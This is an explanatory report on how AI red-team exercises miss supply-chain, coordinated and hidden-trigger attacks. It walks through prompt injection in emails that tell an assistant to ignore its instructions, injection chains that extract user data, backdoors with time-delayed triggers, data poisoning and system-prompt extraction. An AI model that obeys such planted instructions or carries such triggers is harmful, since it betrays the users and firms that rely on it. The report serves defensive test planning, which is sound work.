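# Red-Teaming Coverage for AI Systems: Supply-Chain, Coordinated and Hidden-Trigger Attacks

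## What AI red-teaming is and what coverage means

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find failures before real attackers or users do. The testers may work for the company that built the system or for a contractor, or they may take part independently, as at public events open to anyone. In most published exercises, testers type prompts into a finished language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) and try to get an answer its developer has forbidden. Automation changes who does this work more than how the test is designed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which an attacking model writes the prompts, a target model answers them and a judge model evaluates the answers.

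A red-teaming exercise can test prompts thoroughly and still leave most of the system untested. The flaw may be in the training data or in third-party software, or it may be a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular date.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game that the Prussian army took up in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the formal military use of the term to the 1960s.

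In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon that an organisation sets up red teams to challenge its own "plans, programs, assumptions". It counted devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams, as well as teams that play the enemy. One of its examples was a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for weaknesses the Soviet Union might exploit to threaten American missile submarines. Another was a 1998 committee under Donald Rumsfeld that reviewed the same data on missile threats as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions, without attacking anything. The board remarked that people already held "different views about what constitutes a red team", so disagreement over the term predates its use for chatbots.

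Computer security mainly kept the half of red-teaming that involves playing the enemy. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams for classified systems in the 1980s. The target was still a whole organisation. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a *red team* as an authorised group that emulates an adversary's attack on an enterprise, and a *red team exercise* as targeting the organisation's missions and business processes. A security red team may therefore try the locks on the building or telephone an employee and pretend to be from the IT department.

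Microsoft formed its AI red team from existing security teams in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team first looked for ordinary software vulnerabilities and for inputs that fool older machine-learning models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In October 2023, a US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues objected that this definition leaves open almost every detail, including which flaws to look for, who looks for them, with what resources, and who must act on the results.

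Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that, in practice, organizers usually gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit undesirable behaviour and then analyse the results. Participants elicit this behaviour mainly by prompting.

AI red-teaming dropped the earlier practice of questioning the plan itself. Majumdar and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance, retirement) and want red teams to work in all of them, starting by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. By the time a tester receives a finished model, the developer has already chosen the data, the components and the suppliers. One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that he had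 understood red-teaming as telling an organisation when it lacked a proper risk assessment, and that breaking models was not part of his job.

The term has broadened in another respect, because AI red teams also look for harms that involve no attacker, such as biased or false answers to an ordinary user. Microsoft's scheme for describing attacks even covers users who run into a failure by accident. Some security people dislike this. "They say, that's not really red-teaming," another practitioner said of his colleagues. Participants in the workshop behind *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though the centre noted that other researchers and testers disagree. The meaning also seems to vary by employer. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers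 at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks that look for technical risks, while staff of technology companies described more interpretive work, judging responses and human factors. In April 2025 the international standards bodies ISO/IEC registered a technical specification on AI red-teaming that includes terminology in its scope. A shared vocabulary would help, but buyers of red-teaming will still have to ask what the testers attacked.

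Neighbouring kinds of test are easier to tell apart:

- A benchmark runs a fixed set of test items against a model and scores the answers, so it measures harms that somebody has already defined, whereas a red team can go looking for new ones.
- An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated requirements, whereas a red team looks for whatever would let an adversary succeed, whether or not a requirement mentions it.
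- A penetration test looks for exploitable holes in a technical target, whereas a red team in the security sense also examines the people and procedures around that target.

### The model and the system around it

Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant that reads their email, answers questions about it and drafts replies. The assistant runs on a language model that an AI company hosts and rents to the firm. The firm has adjusted the model's behaviour with an adapter, a small add-on that it trained on old correspondence. The assistant can look up passages in a store of company documents, and it has tools for searching the web, booking meetings and sending messages. A filter screens what goes in and out, and a few dozen open-source software packages connect these parts. The assistant is an agent because it acts through tools as well as producing text.

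Testing the model means sending prompts to the rented model and reading the answers. Testing the system means attacking the assistant as the firm runs it, through any part an attacker could reach. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues that closely fits this assistant, a scammer sends an employee an email whose hidden text tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and show the employee a malicious link. The scammer does this without opening the chat window. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models often fail to separate the instructions they should follow from the material they are meant to read.

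A test of the bare model might well uncover that weakness, but it could not show how far an attacker would get with it. In one Microsoft operation, testers first used prompt injections to learn which internal functions an application had. They then used another injection to make it write a script that called those functions, ran the script, and extracted private user data. The model alone has no such functions or data. CSET makes the same point about an app that exchanges data with a weather service and a search engine, where testing only the language model will not reveal failures that arise between the services.

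Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components with the right controls. A prompt that makes the rented model misbehave may therefore fail against the firm's assistant, because the filter stops it or the assistant lacks permission to do the harmful thing. If the misbehaviour does get through, the harm depends on the use. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare using a model for creative writing with using the same model to summarise patient records.

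Model tests are still useful, because hundreds of products may be built on one base model, and a flaw in it is worth knowing about in all of them. But the firm in the example has deployed an assistant, and a test of the model alone does not cover the whole assistant.

### Threat models, coverage and gaps

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what access and aims they have, which parts of the system they would use, and what harm would result. For the email assistant, one line might read, "An outsider who can send email to staff, but has no other access, plants instructions in an email in order to read confidential messages." NIST's entry *threat modeling* describes it as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence. Sinha and colleagues criticise AI red teams for leaving their threat models implicit, which makes it hard for anyone else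 to see what a test was supposed to rule out.

Coverage is the share of the threats in a stated threat model that an exercise tested, together with the depth of each test. Some practitioners define it more broadly. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe coverage as a comprehensive view of the entire "harm surface" of a model or system. That is a fine ambition, but it is hard to report against because nobody has a list of every harm a system could do, so a team can't say what fraction it has examined. With a stated threat model, the team can report what fraction of the listed threats it tested.

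An incomplete threat model can make coverage look better than it is, whether the omissions are deliberate or not. Suppose the firm's threat model lists ten threats and the red team tests eight. Coverage is eight out of ten, and the team should add that it spent two weeks on five of the threats and an afternoon on the other three. If the assistant also faces an eleventh threat that nobody listed, such as a corrupted software package, the reported coverage is still eight out of ten. Had the firm dropped the two untested threats before the exercise, the team could have reported full coverage, even though the assistant would have been just as exposed.

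This report therefore uses a separate term, "coverage gap", for a threat that the deployed system faces but the exercise did not test, whether or not the threat model listed it. The firm has three such gaps, and its paperwork shows only the two that its threat model listed. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the underlying point when it calls risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery".

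Much of that decision is made in the rules of engagement, the agreement between testers and system owner on scope, access, limits and reporting. NIST's entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* says that the parties establish these rules before a security test starts, and that the rules authorize the team to carry out defined activities without further permission. Sinha and colleagues add legal protection for the testers and a timetable for disclosing their findings. The rules can create a gap in coverage before testing starts. If the firm's agreement allows the testers to use only the chat window, they cannot place a doctored file in the document store, even if doctored files are prominent in the threat model.

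A clean result is a test run in which the testers observed no failure. As CSET notes, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, so a clean result is evidence that a flaw is absent only to the extent that the method could have found it. Testers can check a method's ability to find a flaw with a positive control, which is a test on a system they know has that flaw.

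### Three families of attack that prompting tends to miss

**Supply-chain attacks** reach an AI system through something it takes from elsewhere, such as training data, base models, adapters, software packages, tools or hosted services. For example, an attacker could add malicious code to an update of the package that the email assistant uses to open attachments, causing it to copy messages to an outside address. The model itself is unchanged, so testing its answers would not reveal the attack. In data poisoning, an attacker tries to change what the system does by placing harmful material in its training data or in documents that the assistant retrieves. This is a supply-chain attack when the data come from outside. Majumdar and colleagues list both compromised libraries and poisoned data among the things a red team should examine while a system is being built.

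**Coordinated attacks** divide the work among several people, accounts, models or agents, and each part may look harmless. For example, one sender emails the firm to say that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the assistant files the message. A week later, a different sender asks for payment of an invoice "to the details on file". AI agents that pass work to one another can also carry out such attacks, and Majumdar and colleagues warn of vulnerabilities that emerge only when agents coordinate. A lone tester with a single account will have trouble reproducing either situation.

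**Hidden-trigger attacks** depend on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour built into a model that appears only under a chosen condition. This condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a context or a date. For example, the assistant might summarise email faithfully except when a message names one particular company, in which case it leaves out any complaint about that company. Testers whose messages never name the company will see only faithful summaries. With a time-delayed trigger, also called a time bomb, the behaviour depends on a date or a later event, so even a tester who asks the right question may ask it too early. Sinha and colleagues write that when failures emerge only in rare situations, it is often unclear how to find them.

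The families overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. "Supply-chain" refers to how the attacker gets in, "coordinated" to how many actors are involved, and "hidden-trigger" to when the harm appears. A single attack can have any combination of these features, as some cases against the email assistant show.

| Attack | Comes through the supply chain | Uses several actors | Waits for a trigger |
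|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious package update copies out messages at once | Yes | No | No |
| Two senders split a fraudulent payment request | No | Yes | No |
| An engineer at the firm trains the adapter to misbehave after a set date | No | No | Yes |
| A purchased dataset contains examples that plant a trigger phrase | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ten contributors each add a few such examples to a public dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |

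An exercise with one test per family can miss the last case. A reviewer who inspects each contributor's records separately may find too little in any one set to raise an alarm. A tester who prompts the finished model without the trigger phrase will see nothing wrong. A team can scan the software packages for known vulnerabilities and truthfully report that it tested the supply chain, even if it never looked at the dataset.

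## Why exercises leave these scenarios out

A red team hired to test the email assistant would probably spend most of its time at the chat window. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this. Teams skip the planning that would show them other ways to attack the system, and their instructions and lists of harms lead them to focus on prompts. Their employers may want only certain kinds of findings. Teams also tend to receive the system late, with little access to anything behind the interface.

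The evidence for these explanations is uneven. It consists of a count of published papers, one large experiment, one small one, two sets of interviews and a lot of argument. None of it includes a count of how many exercises left out supply-chain, coordinated or hidden-trigger attacks, so it can help explain the omission but doesn't show how common it is. Some omissions are also deliberate, since a team with two weeks may have good reason to try the most common attacks first.

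### Planning stages missing from the papers

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* in 2025. The review covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, which attack ordinary software and networks. Sinha and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the review, charted which stages of an engagement each group of papers mentioned. No AI paper reported pre-engagement work, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, and no cyber paper did.

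In security work, the testers and the owner first agree on the scope and on which attackers to imitate, a stage called pre-engagement. The testers then scan the target to map its machines, software and services, and analyse what they find to decide which weaknesses an attacker could use. For the email assistant, the testers and owner would decide in pre-engagement whether to imitate one scammer or several working together. A scan would find the adapter, the document store and a few dozen packages, and the testers could ask where each came from. During vulnerability analysis, they might ask who could have altered the adapter's training examples. A team that skips these stages and starts with the chat window may never consider these questions.

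The figure of zero out of 99 describes only what the papers report. A team may agree its scope with a client and never write that up, and a researcher publishing a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules) may have no client. Every AI paper describes an attack on an AI component almost by definition, since otherwise it would hardly count as AI red-teaming. Some of the cyber papers may concern systems that contained no AI. Companies may also work differently from researchers, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* asks whether industry, too, mostly sticks to prompts or takes a broader approach. The comparison is good evidence that the published AI literature neglects planning, but weaker evidence about what commercial teams do.

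SEI's *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPASec of AIE* (2026), a set of slides, reduces the review to two criticisms of generative-AI red-teaming: it focuses narrowly on attacking the model instead of the system, and it lacks a connection to real-world harm. The second may do as much as the first to keep the three families out. A team that starts from a harm, such as money leaving the firm's account, has to consider forged invoices and doctored software as well as prompts. According to Sinha and colleagues, critics of jailbreak research say that it often ignores easier routes to the same end, such as finding the forbidden content with a web search, and that it values small gains in success rate over downstream effects.

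The usual way of scoring exercises reinforces these omissions. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes the attack success rate, the share of test inputs that draw a forbidden response, as the standard metric across the literature. The metric suits an exercise made of thousands of prompts. A malicious package update that sends out copies of messages involves no test inputs, so finding one would not change the score.

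The available tools also limit what red teams test. Cyber red teams can use large, well-maintained collections of attack tools such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, but Sinha and colleagues describe the open-source tools for AI red-teaming as mostly research code that is often unmaintained and doesn't cover much of the software around the model. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* uses the example of a bank that hires a red team to show how the choice of equipment makes some tests possible and others impractical. Lockpicks may be essential for testing the building, but they could arouse suspicion if the testers are trying to talk their way past the staff. Both arguments are based on how tools work, and neither source measures how often a team dropped a test because it lacked a tool.

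Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cyber red-teaming and inherit its planning stages. Opponents reply that AI differs in kind from other software, and that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing technology. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers don't care about the distinction and take the easiest route. This argument is convincing for much of the supply chain, because a malicious package works the same way whether or not the application contains a model. It is less convincing for hidden triggers because, as Sinha and colleagues themselves observe, an AI failure may come from particular pieces of data whose effect shows up only later, whereas common software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes. A cyber team with excellent planning could include the training data in its test plan and still not know how to examine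 it.

### Instructions that point at the prompt

An exercise's instructions influence what testers find. Feffer and colleagues measured this in their 2026 study of framing, which began with a review of 38 human exercises and 190 automated methods. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, the harms named, the use of examples, the expertise expected of testers, the time allowed and the part of the system under attack. Some were a single sentence and others ran to more than 500 words. One told people only to make the AI "behave badly".

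The ranges the researchers found give some hints about the missing scenarios. The part under attack ranged from chat windows on plain text models to programming interfaces on deployed agents, with no mention of training data or software packages. Exercises lasted between thirty minutes and two weeks, which is short if the harmful behaviour starts only when a real date arrives. Of the human exercises the researchers classified by how people worked, 14 were individual and five were team efforts, and even a team may only share ideas for prompts. But the way the researchers selected exercises partly explains these gaps. They excluded cybersecurity exercises, along with methods that use neither prompts nor fine-tuning (further training of a model), because they wanted instructions to study, so a test of the software supply chain was unlikely to get into their sample.

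For the experiment, the researchers took five real instruction texts, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each text to name one of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm or harm to autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life with an emphasis on instructions for making the poison ricin. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and improved them with PAIR, a published method that rewrites a prompt over several attempts. The researchers ran 22,500 attacks against five open-weight models, and 20,812 gave usable results. A judge model scored each response on a ten-point scale, and six or more counted as a success.

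| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate, all targets together |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named at the middle level | 16.1% |
| One specific harm named | 17.3% |
| Short text | 18.0% |
| Medium-length text | 14.9% |
| Long text | 19.2% |
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

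These averages include some large differences. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, and about 5% when they named loss of life or ricin. The researchers suggest that the specific requests triggered the model's refusals while the broad ones got past them. For psychological harm, however, the most specific instructions worked best.

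The kind of harm requested affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model. Changing the harm altered the odds by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Still, the statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model, one of the most capable available, first as the attacker and then as the target.

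The evidence is strongest for the kind of harm and the level of detail, because the researchers set those themselves. They did not vary length, examples or definitions independently. Whether a text had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from, so some other difference between the originals could explain those results. All the main figures also depend on one judge model.

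None of this measured whether exercises omit the three families. The researchers held the attack surface fixed and attacked only by sending prompts to a model, so no run could have reached a dataset or a second account, or tested for a planted trigger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats red-teaming results as estimates of a quantity that a threat model must first define, and on that view these success rates describe only prompting. Extending the findings to supply chains is a modest inference. If wording changes the results among testers doing the same kind of work, testers whose instructions never mention the adapter's supplier will probably not test it. Feffer and colleagues similarly argue, about their own subject, that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were never instructed to look for.

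### A fixed list of harms

Automated exercises often take their targets from a benchmark, so somebody else chose the harms, possibly years earlier and for a different product. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that contests between human and automated red teams measure how well an attacker searches a given threat model. Automated attackers find more vulnerabilities on several benchmarks, faster and more cheaply, but Gaikwad thinks some readers misread these results when they conclude that human testers are becoming dispensable. A better search of the threat model doesn't reveal the harms missing from it. Somebody has to notice them, which usually takes familiarity with a setting where they occur.

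The main precedent comes from cryptography. Gaikwad recounts that for roughly two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system by the strength of its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and found that almost none of it involved breaking the mathematics; thieves had exploited faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and the habits of staff. Researchers with other backgrounds later showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by timing a device or measuring the current it drew, or could break a system by provoking hardware errors. Decades of improvement in automated codebreaking had not produced any of these classes of attack.

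The parallel with supply-chain attacks is close, since Anderson's thieves also went around the part that the experts were testing, but it is still an analogy that Gaikwad chose because it fits. A second example of a test that works within its own limits comes from medicine. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Such cases show that a field can overlook a whole class of failure for years, but they don't show how often this happens in AI red-teaming.

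Gaikwad also ran a small test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard public set of harmful requests. He gave the model each request in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a second model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. He dropped 25 requests about copyright because they turned out to measure ability. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. The remaining 75 requests drew no unsafe answers in English. Their 375 translations drew 35 (9.3%), with at least one in each of the five languages, and 24 of the 35 came from the 25 "contextual" requests.

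The sample is small, and the labels are uncertain. No Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind the 24% rate for contextual requests in that language, and Gaikwad acknowledges that translation and labelling errors may both contribute. He reports that a gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0013), but his test treats the 375 translated prompts as independent when they are the same 75 requests in five languages. The English result was zero in 75, which is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%. The direction of the result is believable, and Gaikwad cites larger studies that agree with it, but the exact size deserves little weight.

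This test is also hard to use as support for the wider argument, because only the language changed and the harms stayed the same. It shows that an English test can miss failures already on its own list, which is a real coverage gap, but it doesn't show anyone discovering a new kind of harm. Once a person had decided to try other languages, an automated pipeline easily found the unsafe answers. That fits Gaikwad's division of labour, in which people widen the scope and machines search it, although one small test can't establish a general rule.

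One result that Gaikwad says would count against the thesis is an automated attacker, confined to an English-centred list, finding harms specific to other cultures as often as people from those cultures do. He also considers the objection that developers can wait for incidents and then add them to the list. He accepts that this works to a degree, since an earlier study had reported a 79% success rate for such attacks on GPT-4 in 2023. But he replies that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include harms to other people. Gaikwad does not discuss another weakness of the objection, which is that a hidden trigger such as a time bomb produces no incidents to learn from until it goes off.

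### What testers say about their work

Interviews can show how organizations turn a list of harms into individual assignments. *Organization Matters* reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. One worked at a large social media platform on a system that writes comments under users' posts. Each of the four people on his team monitored an assigned set of keywords, and he said that their discussions stayed within those keywords. A team like that could complete all its assigned work without checking where the comment-writing model came from.

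Management can also stop a test because it is succeeding. A tester at an outsourcing firm described generating false reports of weather disasters. Leaders at first saw promotional value in the reports, then became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defenders. The study groups such pressures under organisational resistance, inertia and "mediocracy". According to earlier research it cites, companies have reason to keep red-teaming results private because disclosure can damage their reputation. If so, the published record may understate both what companies test and what they find.

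One of these testers, also at an outsourcing firm, included data contamination among his strategies and said that generative AI opens new routes of attack because its systems cannot be completely closed. The study doesn't report how often he or anyone else tried contaminating data. It focused on harms to users and excluded people whose work did not involve such harms, including two who tested AI systems in textile factories for risks such as substandard cloth. Someone who checks model files for tampering might have been excluded for the same reason. If the interviews contain little about supply chains, the selection of participants may be the cause.

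For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, the collections of prompts on which many tests depend. Twenty of them treated red-teaming as a search through the enormous number of possible prompts. One said the aim was to "cover the whole space of possible queries". Coverage of prompts differs from coverage of a threat model, which is the share of the model that an exercise tests. A team could achieve very high coverage of prompts while testing only one line of the threat model, the one about users who type harmful requests.

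Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked on single-turn tests, in which the tester sends one prompt and judges one answer. Such a test cannot include the two senders who split a fraudulent payment request across a week. The interviewees recognised this limitation and said that good red-teaming should also include longer, more social exchanges. But ten of them had reused existing datasets, and the researchers note that people who reuse datasets work within the original creators' assumptions and categories.

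The figure of 19 in 22 comes from a selective sample. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found participants by searching public collections for language datasets. They left out work on security exploits and code generation, so a specialist in tampered packages would not have qualified. They first invited the makers of the most downloaded and most cited projects. Fifteen participants were PhD students. Three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted, so company red teams are barely present.

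Both studies help explain how tests become narrow, through keyword lists in one case and inherited datasets in the other. Neither can show what proportion of companies test for supply-chain, coordinated or hidden-trigger attacks. They also cannot show whether a change in management or datasets would widen testing, because neither compared organisations before and after such a change.

### Late access and divided ownership

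Timing is the best documented of the remaining causes, though only through interviews. *Organization Matters* reports that companies often red-team a product after building it, just before release. If testers found a suspicious dataset at that point, the company might have to retrain the model and miss the launch, so it has a reason not to ask them to check. Majumdar and colleagues argue for starting at a system's inception, based on reasoning about how flaws enter it, but they do not measure whether teams that start earlier find more flaws.

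Testers who work only through the chat window see only the responses to their own messages, which may show no sign of a trigger or a corrupted package. With access to the adapter's training examples, they could look for the trigger there, and they could catch a package that was copying messages to an outside address by monitoring network traffic.

Outside testers often lack permission even to send hostile prompts. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, received no answer and did not test them. Some openly available models also had licences that forbade this kind of test. The researchers did have authorised access to one proprietary model family. Sinha and colleagues add that the usage policies of leading AI providers often do not protect people doing security research in good faith. These observations concern prompting. Inspecting a supplier's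 training data or build process requires much more access, so it seems reasonable to expect more refusals, but none of these researchers counted them.

The firm with the email assistant rents its model, so it can examine its own adapter, documents and packages but depends on the AI company for anything earlier in the supply chain. Rules of engagement between the firm and its testers cannot grant access that the firm doesn't have. The testers can record the AI company's part as untested. If they leave it out of the report, a reader may assume that somebody else has checked it.

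Exercises sometimes leave these scenarios out because no team is responsible for testing them. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* argues that a definition centred on prompts drops part of what the term meant in cybersecurity and leans towards AI safety, which is concerned with harm from a system's use or misuse. It also reports that some experts consider attacking a model with prompts closer to stress-testing software than to traditional red-teaming. Where a company gives safety and security to separate teams, neither may check a purchased dataset for a planted trigger. The safety team tests how the finished model behaves, the security team scans the software for known vulnerabilities, and each can reasonably assume the dataset is the other's responsibility.

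SEI's literature comparison fits this account, since the AI papers did not cover ordinary software and the cyber papers did not cover AI components. Sinha and colleagues describe two communities with their own researchers, conferences and resources. But the comparison did not look at how companies assign the work, and companies may not divide it the same way. Microsoft, for example, built its AI red team from existing security teams.

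Knowledge can also fail to pass between suppliers. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found and reported a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues say better coordination could potentially have prevented this. A firm that rents its model therefore has reason to ask its supplier which published attacks it has tested against, since a fix at one company does not protect the customers of another.

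## Writing the threat model and deciding what to test

Planning an exercise means working out what could go wrong with a system before anyone tries to break it. Published guides divide this work differently, but between them they call for seven steps, which a planner can take in this order:

1. List the system's components and who supplies each one.
2. Name the people who might attack it and the access each of them has.
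3. State the harms an attack could cause.
4. Check the resulting threats against public catalogues.
5. Agree the rules of engagement.
6. Choose the tests.
7. Record what the exercise leaves out, with reasons.

*AI security testing*, an online guide from the AI Exchange of the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), puts objectives and scope first. A team needs to know early why it is testing, but if it fixes the scope before listing the system's components, it may leave out parts that nobody remembered. It is safer to treat the early scope as a draft and finalize it in the rules of engagement.

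### Components and actors

The steps are easier to follow with an example, and this one is invented. An online furniture shop uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent has six components:

- a base model, which the shop rents from an AI company
- an adapter for customer service, which the shop bought from a small specialist firm
- a system prompt, the standing instructions that the shop's staff wrote for the agent
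- a retrieval store, which holds the shop's policies, product pages and customer reviews
- tools for looking up orders and paying refunds, which a payments company supplies
- a partner's agent, which belongs to a courier and tells the shop's agent where parcels are

OWASP AI Exchange also recommends that planners list every place where outside text can enter and every trust boundary, which is a point where information passes between parts of the system that the owner trusts to different degrees. For the shop, this would show that customer reviews, which anyone can write, are stored in the same place as the refund policy.

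The shop then considers three types of actor. A lone outsider has only a customer account. A supplier or insider can change a component directly. Majumdar and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that most AI experts overlook insiders. A coordinated group has several people or accounts. Sinha and colleagues recommend profiling each likely attacker using reports of real attacks and the system's own activity records. The shop might find that most of its past fraud came from groups of linked accounts.

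| Component | Lone outsider | Supplier or insider | Coordinated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prompts it into a forbidden answer **(chat)** | Alters the model before the shop rents it | Splits a forbidden request into harmless parts |
| Adapter | Passes off a doctored copy as the real one | Trains in a hidden behaviour | Adds a few bad training examples each |
| System prompt | Gets the agent to reveal or ignore it **(chat)** | Edits it to weaken the refund rules | Extracts it piece by piece |
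| Retrieval store | Hides instructions in a product review | Changes the refund policy | Posts reviews that support the same false claim |
| Tools | Talks the agent into an improper refund **(chat)** | Ships an altered update | Makes many small claims that avoid human review |
| Partner's agent | Hides instructions in a delivery note | Makes it report false deliveries | Confirms a false story from both ends |

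Each of these 18 attacks could take effect immediately or wait for a condition, such as a date or a particular product name. Six components, three actor types and two kinds of activation make 36 cells. A tester with one account and a chat window covers about three of them, the immediate versions of the attacks marked "chat". The count is approximate because a prompt to the base model also passes through the adapter, so a generous planner might add a fourth cell. But the tester has not tried to replace the adapter with a doctored copy, and would find a hidden behaviour in it only by chance.

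Three cells out of 36 is about 8%, but this figure depends partly on how the planner draws the grid, so it is not a safety score. If the shop counted its four tools separately instead of as one group, it would have nine components and 54 cells. The same tester, having tried all four tools, would then cover six cells, or 11%, with no extra work.

The cells also carry very different risks. Suppose the shop expects attacks to cost it £60,000 a year, and the three cells the tester covered, 8% of the grid, account for half of that. Now suppose that estimate left out a hidden behaviour in the adapter that has a 1% chance each year of causing a £10 million loss. Including it adds £100,000 to the expected yearly loss, and the tester's share falls from 50% to about 19%. Weighting the cells by risk is therefore more informative than counting them, but the result can depend heavily on one probability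 that nobody knows well. The grid is more useful as a list of things to consider than as a source of percentages.

### Working back from the harm

The grid tells the shop where an attack might come from, but it doesn't say what the attacker would gain or what the shop would lose. Microsoft's AI red team has published a scheme that connects the two. Bullwinkel and colleagues developed it over more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products, and it describes each attack in five parts:

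- *System*: the model or application under test.
- *Actor*: the person or persons the testers imitate, who may be hostile or an ordinary user.
- *Tactics, techniques and procedures*: the stages of the attack, the methods for each stage and the exact steps.
- *Weakness*: the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- *Impact*: the resulting harm, such as stolen data or dangerous content.

Impact comes last in the scheme, but the Microsoft team recommends starting with it and working backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. In their experience, starting from attack methods is less likely to produce findings that matter in the real world. For the shop, testers who start from "money leaves through false refunds" would arrive at the group making small claims, the altered refund policy and the altered tool, as well as the persuasive customer in the chat.

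One of Microsoft's cases shows how this can uncover a flaw outside the model. The team tested an application that used generative AI to process video and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program, inside it. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious video and potentially reached resources inside the company's network. The application's owner updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

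The scheme has no separate part for a trigger, so a planner has to remember to write one into the procedure. It can accommodate the coordinated or delayed attacks that exercises tend to omit, but the five cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in detail don't include an example. Each involves a single actor, and none involves a hidden trigger.

Feffer and colleagues proposed a different aid in their 2024 survey, a bank of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Several would expose gaps in a prompt-only plan for the shop. The team would have to say which version of the model it is evaluating, including any fine-tuning, which brings up the adapter. It would have to say whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's, and one person with one account doesn't match a group of fraudsters. It would also have to explain why it chose one vulnerability over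 others, which is hard if it didn't consider any others. Feffer and colleagues drew the questions from a review of six industry exercises and the research literature, but left it to future work to evaluate whether the bank improves an exercise.

Neither aid makes a planner think systematically about time. For that, the seven lifecycle stages of Majumdar and colleagues are more useful, because they cover periods when no finished agent exists and periods long after the test. Applied to the shop, they suggest questions like these:

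| Stage | Question for the shop |
|---|---|
| Inception | What must the agent never be able to do? |
| Design | What happens if the courier's agent sends false information? |
| Data | Who can add to the store, or to the adapter's training examples? |
| Development | Who could change the code or a software package before release? |
| Deployment | How do updates reach the live agent, and can the shop reverse a bad one? |
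| Maintenance | Would anyone notice a gradual rise in improper refunds? |
| Retirement | What customer data would remain in backups? |

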